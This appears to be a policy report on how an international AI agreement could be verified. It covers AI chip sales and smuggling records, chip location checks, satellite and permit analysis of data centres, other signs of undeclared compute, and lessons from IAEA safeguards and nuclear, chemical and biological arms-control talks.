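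The IAEA asks companies to report suspicious orders for nuclear goods to it. A similar system for AI could ask chip designers, server makers and distributors to report the buyer and its real owners, the model and number of chips, the address where they will run, and the power supply there. The power supply is easy to check against the number of chips. Ten thousand H100s need roughly 10 megawatts, so a customer who orders that many for a building with 2 megawatts has ordered about five times as many as the building can power.

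This might have raised suspicions in the Super Micro case, where the indictment says the front company "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it bought. But the defendants were connected to the supplier, and a dishonest employee would not report his own scheme. An agreement would therefore need reports from several companies about the same order. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these reports with customs data.

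Reporting would also have to continue after the first sale, because a register of first sales alone would miss resales. Epoch AI recounts that in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips in China, and that the New York Times found a similar number. Owners could be required to report each transfer, as car sellers are in many countries.

Someone would still have to check in person. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks buyers of military equipment before the government grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Chip companies already make some visits themselves. A broker arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese company told reporters that its size triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in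 that order as smuggled.

#### Laws and chip location

No law in force seems to give any authority a full register of AI chips and their locations. American export licences record some foreign sales, but the 2023 executive order that made companies report large clusters is no longer in force. American officials later drafted a rule to review chip exports based on the amount of compute, but Fudan University reports that the rule never materialised. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government about AI chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the government planned tighter rules (Fortune, 2025).

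The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe how a chip could verify its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away.

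The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device near the server could then respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem. Existing chips may not be secure enough for the method, and a state with a hidden stock could leave its chips disconnected. A verifier could ask for an inspection when a chip doesn't respond, but only if it knew that the chip existed and who had it.

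### What the records would miss

Renting compute abroad avoids most of these checks. A state's developers can use chips in another country over the internet, so no hardware crosses the state's border. The cloud company would correctly declare the chips as its own, so the chip balance would show no discrepancy. Epoch AI says that American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips this way, subject to some restrictions on who they are and what they do. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that there are no caps on how much a customer may rent, and that providers do not publish the amount.

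Developers can even bring their data by hand. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to identify their customers. Under an AI agreement, they could also report any customer who uses, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month, roughly what a 10^25 FLOP training run would take. Customers could split the work among several accounts or providers, though training across separate providers would be slower and harder to organise. This gap seems the easiest to narrow, because cloud companies already keep billing records.

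Chips that a state makes for itself are harder to trace because they never pass through customs. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But if Nvidia produced 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, even 4% of that would be 400,000, enough for four large clusters.

A state's imports of chip parts provide a partial check on how many AI chips it could have made. If it had imported 600,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory and each accelerator needed six, it could make at most 100,000 accelerators from them. But the parts may have been imported years earlier. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that Huawei stockpiled memory and chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) before export controls took effect, and that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies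 for Chinese firms. A verifier would have to reconstruct those stocks from old sales records, and the check would no longer work if China learned to make enough memory itself.

Nobody has complete records for older chips either. Epoch AI's sales figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three designers it covers. Epoch AI argues that recent sales make up most of the stock, and a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year supports this, since chips more than four years old would then be under 3% of all the compute ever sold. But in a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about half a million. Many of those chips will have failed or become too expensive to run, but a state could keep 100,000 of them in a warehouse and claim to have scrapped them, and nobody could disprove this from sales records.

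## Could imagery, hiring and publications expose an undeclared AI programme?

To train a model, a state has to install its chips in a building, power them, cool them and employ people who know how to run them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Outsiders might notice a building that uses that much power even if the chips inside never appeared in sales records.

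Epoch AI keeps a public database of frontier data centres, which it launched with 13 large American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Companies have publicly announced many of the sites it tracks, so the database mostly shows how well outsiders can find and measure data centres that nobody is trying very hard to hide.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

The first lead is often text. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers look through company announcements, news, social media and other people's databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.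 Looking for one site can also turn up others. While searching an Ohio business park for part of a Meta data centre, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

A data centre can look much like a warehouse or factory from above. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features. Boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof, are cooling equipment. Rows of boxes along the walls are usually diesel generators for power cuts. Data centres also normally have a substation nearby, although in China a building often covers it.

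Permits supply much of the remaining detail. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some also include blueprints and the owner's name. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a clue to the site's size, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power. Many governments don't publish such permits, and a state with a secret programme would be very unlikely to publish one for its main site.

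Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment indicates how much power they draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, calls it "a very useful clue" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from features such as its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. Then:

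power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

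The method is usually less exact than that. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, but it had tuned the model partly on the same cases. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they realised was far too much for a building of that size.

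Combining several sources gives a better estimate. Epoch AI had six separate figures for the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips, and it settled on 147 megawatts.

The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. They seldom know the type of chip, so they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This guess can matter more than the fan count. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for computing in September 2026, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. The 2028 mix of chips would do about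 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt as the 2026 mix, so an analyst who measured the power exactly but guessed the wrong chips could still be badly wrong about the compute.

#### How much of the world's compute has Epoch AI found?

Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI's database covers 15% of frontier AI chips. That figure seems to date from the database's launch in November 2025, when its 13 sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 45% as of 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%.

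Tripling the coverage in a year is impressive for a public project. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at the sites it tracks and the world total. The remaining 55% isn't necessarily hidden, since the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and prioritises large ones. The coverage figure also doesn't measure how many secret sites the researchers would find, because nobody knows whether the world total includes any.

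### What images add to permits and company statements

An image is most useful when it can be compared with a statement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* makes such comparisons for two data centres.

Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company had also said the data centre would be operating by the third quarter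 of 2025, and it later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, is closer to a safeguards case because the permit worked somewhat like a declaration. In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35 by April 2025, which the study calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and it later received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, confirming that the company had corrected the discrepancy. But a foreign verifier would need permission to fly over the site to take photographs like the ones that revealed the extra turbines.

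Images can also help estimate capacity before anyone announces it. At Colossus, one substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had listed at 150 megawatts, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity, which agreed with the utility's later plans. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes a published figure of 300. That is precise enough to distinguish Colossus from an ordinary office data centre, but not to check an exact declaration.

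The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are good for following the construction of data centres but poorly suited to finding them without other leads. For example, an image of Ajman from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that would have led an analyst to expect a data centre. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources do not independently confirm the value of the method.

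Cost is another obstacle to searching a whole country. Commercial images start at around $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million at that price. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel covers ten metres, and Epoch AI wants pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count fans. A verifier could look for new construction in the free images and buy detailed ones of the most suspicious places. A state could avoid this first check by putting its computers in an existing factory, since it would not need to clear any land.

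### Can satellites find every site above 10 megawatts?

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one test of a data-centre recognition program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

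The limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, because the largest site the program missed had 3.2 megawatts and the sample contained none between those sizes. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is stronger evidence the more sites were tested. With ten sites, a program that misses a quarter of such sites would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. With a hundred, the chance would be practically zero.

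Recognising a data centre in a test is also much easier than finding one in a country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 500,000 large buildings, of which 50 are unknown data centres above 10 megawatts. If a program found all 50 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms. About one flag in a hundred would be correct, and someone would have to check them all.

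Koopmanschap and Barten support the estimate with an argument about cooling. Computers that draw 10 megawatts fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building would look odd. This is a sensible clue, but a state could put the computers in a much larger building or beside a factory with its own cooling towers.

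Some commercial data centres already lack one visual clue, obvious fans outside. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard buildings have this design and can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. It expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. It also warns that it may overlook sites below 100 megawatts because they attract little news. Even if a satellite can show a 20-megawatt site clearly, an analyst needs a reason to look there.

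The amount of compute that a megawatt can support also changes. Scher and Thiergart put the power needed by the servers for 10,000 H100s at about 13 megawatts, excluding other equipment. Ten megawatts for computing would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the Omaha site's current ratio and about 22,900 at the ratio projected for 2028. If satellites could find every site above 10 megawatts and none below, the compute that a state could hide in one building would nearly triple in two years.

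The size a verifier needs to detect depends on the rule. The table uses the computing rate assumed earlier and, for the three smaller sizes, Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of cooling. The two ceilings are the lowest and highest in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| H100-equivalents | What cooling looks like from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
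|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Large arrays of cooling equipment | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a container | 9½ months | 790 years |

If an agreement set a training compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a single site would need far more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to exceed it within a useful time. Satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large, unless the state concealed it or spread the run over several smaller ones. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, a state could exceed it within a month in a building with no more air conditioning than a hotel, which satellites would be less likely to identify.

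All of this assumes that nobody hides the building on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that with active concealment one cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records might help if the local utility cooperated, but a state could present the site as something else, such as a cryptocurrency mine. The American government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A site could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s.

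### Signs from people, papers, money and data

If the building looks ordinary, analysts have to rely on other traces of the work. Most are weak indicators because legal AI projects leave them too.

**Recruitment.** Training a model on thousands of chips at once is a specialised skill. If a government laboratory that had declared only a small cluster began hiring dozens of engineers with that experience, a verifier could ask why. The laboratory might be planning to rent chips from a cloud company, or hoping for a larger budget. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring researchers' employment, and Aaron Scher is a co-author of both.

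**Researchers' movements.** If twenty well-known engineers left AI companies within six months and none announced a new job, they might have joined a secret programme, or a start-up that isn't ready to talk to the press. The evidence for a secret programme would be stronger if several had moved to a town with a large new building and no known AI company. Analysts could follow up by talking to former colleagues. Scher and Thiergart consider human sources such as whistleblowers, leaks and interviews feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues caution that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

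**Papers and patents.** A paper can expose a computing project, as staff publications exposed Egypt's nuclear experiments. An institute might describe a training run too large for its declared chips, though a cloud company's invoice could show that it had rented more. Patents take longer to reveal a project because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing.

A sudden lack of papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this probably meant a secret bomb project. He was right. The same inference would be weaker in AI today, since companies often keep their methods secret just to stay ahead of competitors.

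A public tender for chips, cooling equipment or networking may name the buyer and the delivery address. C4ADS used Chinese procurement records to identify universities and institutes that had bought 56 restricted chips. But a large order for cooling equipment could equally come from a hospital or a weather service. A secret programme could also buy through a private company, which may not have to invite public bids.

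**Funding.** A big budget shows that a government could afford a large project, but gives little evidence of whether part of it is secret. Bloomberg (2026) reported in June that China was planning to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, mainly from government debt and state investment funds. The plan was still in early discussions and had an ordinary purpose, to pool the country's scattered computing resources and give businesses better access to them. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site cost $9 billion. At the same cost per unit of compute, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $4.5 billion, or 1.5% of the Chinese plan. An outside analyst could not tell from the total whether someone had set that much aside for a hidden cluster.

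**Data purchases.** Developers buy text and pay experts to write examples or grade a model's answers. An unknown buyer that ordered 100,000 worked solutions in advanced mathematics would probably be training a model to reason, but it might only be adapting a small model for a tutoring company, so the order would be weak evidence of how much compute was involved. The contractor may know more about the customer than outsiders could find out.

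### Combining the signs

None of these signs would justify an accusation by itself. Cankaya (2024), in *Are you secretly training AI?*, argues that a state may be able to hide a single physical sign, such as heat or power use, but that several signs together make large secret training sites detectable. This is plausible, but the project is theoretical and contains no data on how often the signs occur together at innocent sites.

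The calculation depends on whether the signs are independent. This example uses invented numbers. An analyst starts with a 2% chance that a state has an undeclared AI programme, which means odds of 1 to 49. Three reports then arrive. One describes a new building with far more cooling than its stated use requires, another a group of AI engineers who have moved to the same town, and the third a tender for high-speed networking equipment. The analyst judges them to be 5, 3 and 4 times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. These figures are called likelihood ratios, and for independent signs the analyst multiplies them:

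odds = 1/49 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 60/49, or a probability of about 55%

Now suppose the analyst traces the reports and finds that they all repeat one blog post about the building. The writers of the other two had assumed that such a building must need engineers and networking equipment. There is now only one sign, with a ratio of 5:

odds = 1/49 × 5 = 5/49, or a probability of about 9%

At a probability of 55%, the analyst has good reason to ask the government for an explanation and, if an agreement allows it, to request a visit. Announcing a violation would be reckless, because about 45 of every 100 such cases would involve no programme. The analyst should also keep looking for an innocent explanation for all three signs, such as a commercial data centre, which would need the cooling, the engineers and the network.

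A probability of 9% is still more than four times the starting figure, so dropping the suspicion would be a mistake. But a formal demand for access would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, and a verifier that made many such demands would soon lose credibility. The analyst should first take a cheap step, such as buying a detailed image. If 80% of real sites would show AI cooling equipment in such an image, and this one shows an ordinary warehouse, the odds fall to a fifth of their previous value and the probability returns to about 2%. If the image instead provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability rises to about 51% and the analyst should contact the government.

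Deciding how likely a violation must be before a verifier demands an inspection takes political judgement as well as statistics. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which governments disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification.

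Repeated claims are already a problem for anyone counting data centres. The gentic.news article *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, which is labelled as AI-generated, attributes its count to the Federation of American Scientists, whose study contains no such figure. The gentic news account also posted the article on DEV Community, a site for programmers. An analyst who found both versions might think two publications had confirmed the count.

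Analysts can also make too much of finding nothing. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a large Chinese military construction site, probably a protected command centre, might also house data centres for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to conceal a secret programme. That is true, so the lack of evidence doesn't count strongly against the theory, but it doesn't support the theory either, because a site with no AI programme would also show no evidence of one. An analyst would need more specific evidence to strengthen the suspicion, such as a record of AI servers delivered to the site.

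### What are the computers doing?

Analysts may not know what a data centre is for, even if they have found it or the state has declared it. Epoch AI notes that developers may use the same site to experiment on models, train them and deploy them. It can also be unclear who uses a site. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha but marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from cloud providers, and often keep secret which site they use.

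Once a site is finished, its outside changes little. Images may show cars in the car park, which suggest that staff are there, and thermal images can sometimes show whether the machines are on. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 showed all its rooftop cooling in place, but the company's thermal review rated it as not operational. SynMax has a commercial interest in promoting this kind of analysis, but the case is a reason not to assume that installed equipment is in use.

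Analysts cannot tell forbidden training from permitted work by the heat a site gives off. At the rate assumed earlier, a site with Omaha's 199,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. Its operator could secretly do a training run of that size and serve customers for the other 350 days of the year, without changing the roof, the fans or the substation.

The declared purpose of a state's computing may be hard to believe. If a state claimed to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, for example, meteorologists could say whether anyone needs that much. A careful government would choose a more plausible cover story, such as running a popular chatbot, which needs a great many chips.

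A verifier needs information from inside the data centre to check the story. War on the Rocks notes that an agreement could require the operators of known sites to hand over logs of machine use, but operators could falsify them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues describe a scheme with specialised verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that could run the checks without revealing private information. They think verifying rules on AI in data centres could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Someone would first have to build the hardware, and the state would have to allow it into its data centres.

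## Would states accept being judged on outside information?

Before a government opens its data centres to a verifier, it will want to know who decides what counts as evidence against it. IAEA member states argued about this from 2012 to 2014, when several criticized the state-level concept, the practice of planning safeguards for a state as a whole.

### The dispute of 2012–2014

The IAEA had used the concept for years without serious opposition. Mayhew, who interviewed former officials and diplomats, traces the later opposition to several events. In 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the Department of Safeguards, gave a speech calling for an approach that made better use of all available information. He was probably trying to explain an existing practice, but governments took it for a new one. In June 2011 the Board found that Syria had broken its obligations, a decision that relied heavily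 on American intelligence. The next safeguards report then described in detail the IAEA's internal procedures for evaluating states, which the agency had not consulted the Board about.

At the Board's meeting in June 2012, some members asked how the concept worked and where the IAEA was already using it. Russia accused the Secretariat of making decisions on safeguards "behind closed doors". The IAEA had described the concept in several earlier reports, but Mayhew notes that many diplomatic missions in Vienna are small, and one person may have to cover many issues.

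Much of the criticism concerned subjective judgement. Under the older Safeguards Criteria, inspectors did the same things at every plant of a given type, so a government could tell whether the IAEA was treating it like other states. That comparison is harder when analysts decide which acquisition paths matter most in each state. Director General Yukiya Amano replied in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) that the IAEA assessed state-specific factors objectively, did not use them to rate or grade states, and left out political considerations.

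One of these factors is the state's cooperation, which critics thought was too hard to quantify. In 2014 the IAEA listed what it would look at, including whether the state submits complete reports on time, whether it gives inspectors visas and access, and how it responds to questions. Most of these can be checked against records, though judging whether a response is good enough takes some discretion.

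The critics had a stronger case about the search for undeclared work. At declared plants, the IAEA plans its inspections to achieve a 90%, 50% or 20% probability of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared material and activities, it said only that it would describe the level of effort "in more general terms". This is probably unavoidable, because nobody can calculate a reliable detection probability for a whole country. But it leaves states without a numerical standard for the part of safeguards that relies most on outside information.

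Other governments feared unequal treatment. The IAEA also considers the quality of a state's nuclear accounting system, which some thought would count against developing countries. One state that was about to move to the lighter, integrated safeguards worried that it might lose its broader conclusion. Mayhew explains that the IAEA uses the quality of the accounting system to decide how much checking to do itself, and that there is no minimum standard. In theory, though, a state with a poor system could lose the conclusion for a year if the IAEA could not afford the extra work.

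Some governments also suspected that the concept was a "back door" for using the Additional Protocol's measures in states that had not accepted the Protocol. The IAEA promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, and the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, repeated this in its 2014 resolution.

The most important objection for AI was about intelligence. At a symposium in October 2014, Russia's representative on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, complained that states had to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the Secretariat could become a supranational intelligence organisation. The IAEA had already replied that information from third parties was a very small part of what it used. By volume this was clearly true, since each year it received around 700,000 entries in accounting reports and only about 150 reports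 of refused nuclear-related orders. But intelligence from a few governments was enough to start the Syrian case.

Mayhew thinks the fear of manipulation is unfounded, partly because the IAEA exposed the forged documents on Iraq in 2003. Mayhew also argues that the IAEA can act on an allegation only if it concerns a particular place that inspectors can visit. The Iraq case is reassuring, but the second argument would not apply to an AI verifier that had no right to visit sites.

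The dispute continued after Amano's 2013 report, and Mayhew calls the reaction to the report "vitriolic". Tero Varjoranta, who became head of the Department of Safeguards that October, spent much of the next year consulting governments. The IAEA collected their questions in writing and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. Even some of the more vocal critics received the report that followed well. By the end of 2019 the IAEA had developed individual approaches for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements.

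Most governments therefore seem to have accepted the practice, or at least stopped resisting it. But in 2020, Mayhew still described disagreement over what information is relevant to safeguards and over three of the factors: accounting systems, cooperation and the IAEA's past experience in a state.

### Rules for the analysts

The IAEA has rules to limit error and bias in its analysis. When specialists assess an article on uranium conversion, for example, they check whether the source is reputable, whether the results contain technical flaws and whether the work is relevant to safeguards. If a sample contradicts a state's declaration, they check for mislabelling or contamination in the laboratory. A team evaluates each state, and then a director, a departmental committee and a separate quality-assurance section review the team's report. But all these reviewers work for the IAEA and the reports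 are confidential, so the state has to trust that the review was sound.

The Board approved rules on confidentiality in 1997. Staff may see safeguards information only if they need it for their work. The Department of Safeguards keeps this information on a separate network, and employees must continue to protect it after they leave. The IAEA's Statute also forbids staff to take instructions from any government. These rules protect an inspected state's secrets and the governments and companies that supply information about that state.

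Protecting a source can conflict with giving the accused state a fair chance to answer. The IAEA says it always begins its follow-up by approaching the state concerned. But a government that supplies intelligence may not let the IAEA share it with that state, as happened with some of the documents on Iran's past weapons work. The IAEA can partly avoid this problem by asking about the activity instead of the document, since a state can explain what a building is for without knowing who told the IAEA about it.

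Governments also have the final say on whether a state has broken its agreement. The analysts report through the Director General to the Board, where governments vote. In Syria's case, 17 of the 35 members voted for the finding of non-compliance, six voted against, including Russia and China, and eleven abstained. Leaving the decision to governments answers part of Berdennikov's objection, but it also allows a state with enough allies to escape the consequences of good evidence. The IAEA was right about the Syrian reactor, yet the Security Council took no action.

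### The countries exempt from the search

Russia had little to lose from the state-level concept itself, because it is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which the IAEA does not check for undeclared material. This exemption made some sense for a treaty meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Finding a hidden stock of plutonium in the United States in 1970 would have changed little, because the country already had thousands of warheads.

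An AI agreement that copied this exemption would achieve little, because the United States and China have the leading developers and most of the world's AI compute. Both would have to accept a search for undeclared AI work, though neither has ever accepted such a search for nuclear material.

They might offer something less, as the United States has done with the IAEA. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, lets it exclude activities and places of direct significance to its national security. Both governments would probably want a similar exclusion for AI, yet a military or intelligence laboratory is an obvious place for a secret programme. As a compromise, each country could close some sites to inspectors but let them count the chips that enter and leave. Inspectors would not learn what the chips were doing, but they could calculate the largest training run the closed sites could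 carry out.

The superpowers have accepted checks based on outside information when each could collect the information itself. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other with satellites and other "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal its own forces. Neither had to trust a third party's choice of evidence, as Berdennikov complained states must do with the IAEA.

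The United States and China could make a similar promise about AI, for example not to hide a data centre's cooling equipment under a cover. This would make satellite images more useful without revealing any code. But China was never a party to the American–Soviet arms treaties and has much less experience of letting a rival check its promises. Other countries would also have to rely on two governments with reasons to accuse each other.

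### Commercial secrets and spies

Chemical companies had similar fears about inspections during the negotiations for the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators consulted the industry, governments ran trial inspections at working plants, and the final text included rules on confidentiality and managed access. Inspectors now routinely visit ordinary chemical plants. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and only a three-quarters majority of the governing council can stop it. No member demanded one in the first 25 years after the convention entered into force in 1997, so the protections had not been tested in this hardest case.

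The talks on biological weapons went worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and from 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol to add one. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The argument was serious because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so a company might expose its methods to inspectors who still could not tell whether it was breaking the rules.

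AI is closer to the biological case, because its chips also have both permitted and forbidden uses. An inspector who copied a model's weights could take most of what a developer had spent billions of dollars to make. States would also have some historical reason to fear spying. In 1999, press reports revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. There is little trust now, either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, called the American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

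Companies therefore have a reason to prefer outside checks. A satellite image or a record of chip sales does not expose a model's weights. Such information can still be sensitive when combined. A list of every large cluster's location, chip count and supplying substation would help a saboteur. The IAEA's need-to-know rule would make sense for such a list, even if each item came from a public source.

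### How much uncertainty is tolerable?

Even with good evidence and fair rules, governments can disagree about how much checking is enough. War on the Rocks makes a useful comparison with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The United States had once asked for twenty visits a year and came down to seven. The Soviet Union offered two or three and suspected that the Americans wanted more in order to spy.

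To illustrate these numbers, suppose there are 40 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

| Visits a year | Chance of finding the test if there was one | Chance of finding at least one if there were five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 34% |
| 7 | 17.5% | 64% |
| 20 | 50% | 98% |

Inspectors would do better if they chose the most suspicious tremors, but statistics still could not settle how many visits were enough. A government that thought a single secret test could give its enemy a decisive advantage would want at least twenty. One that only wanted to deter a long series of tests might accept three, since a one-in-three chance of exposure could be enough of a deterrent. The Soviet Union also had to weigh what foreign inspectors might learn from each visit, and President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty.

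The three governments avoided the disagreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The treaty they signed in August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries had a good chance of detecting from a distance. It provided for no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for almost thirty years.

Negotiators on AI could make the same choice. If they banned only training runs that need a very large site, they could rely mainly on satellites, chip sales data and intelligence, with fewer inspections. The drawback would probably be similar too, because developers would continue with everything below the limit. A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous work, but governments would have to accept either more intrusive checks or a greater chance of missing a violation.

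### Where do AI agreements stand?

As of December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China provides for verification of AI development. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Washington in September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. China's commerce ministry said that the first session of the dialogue took place during trade talks that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), whereas the American government presented the November session as the first.

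On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

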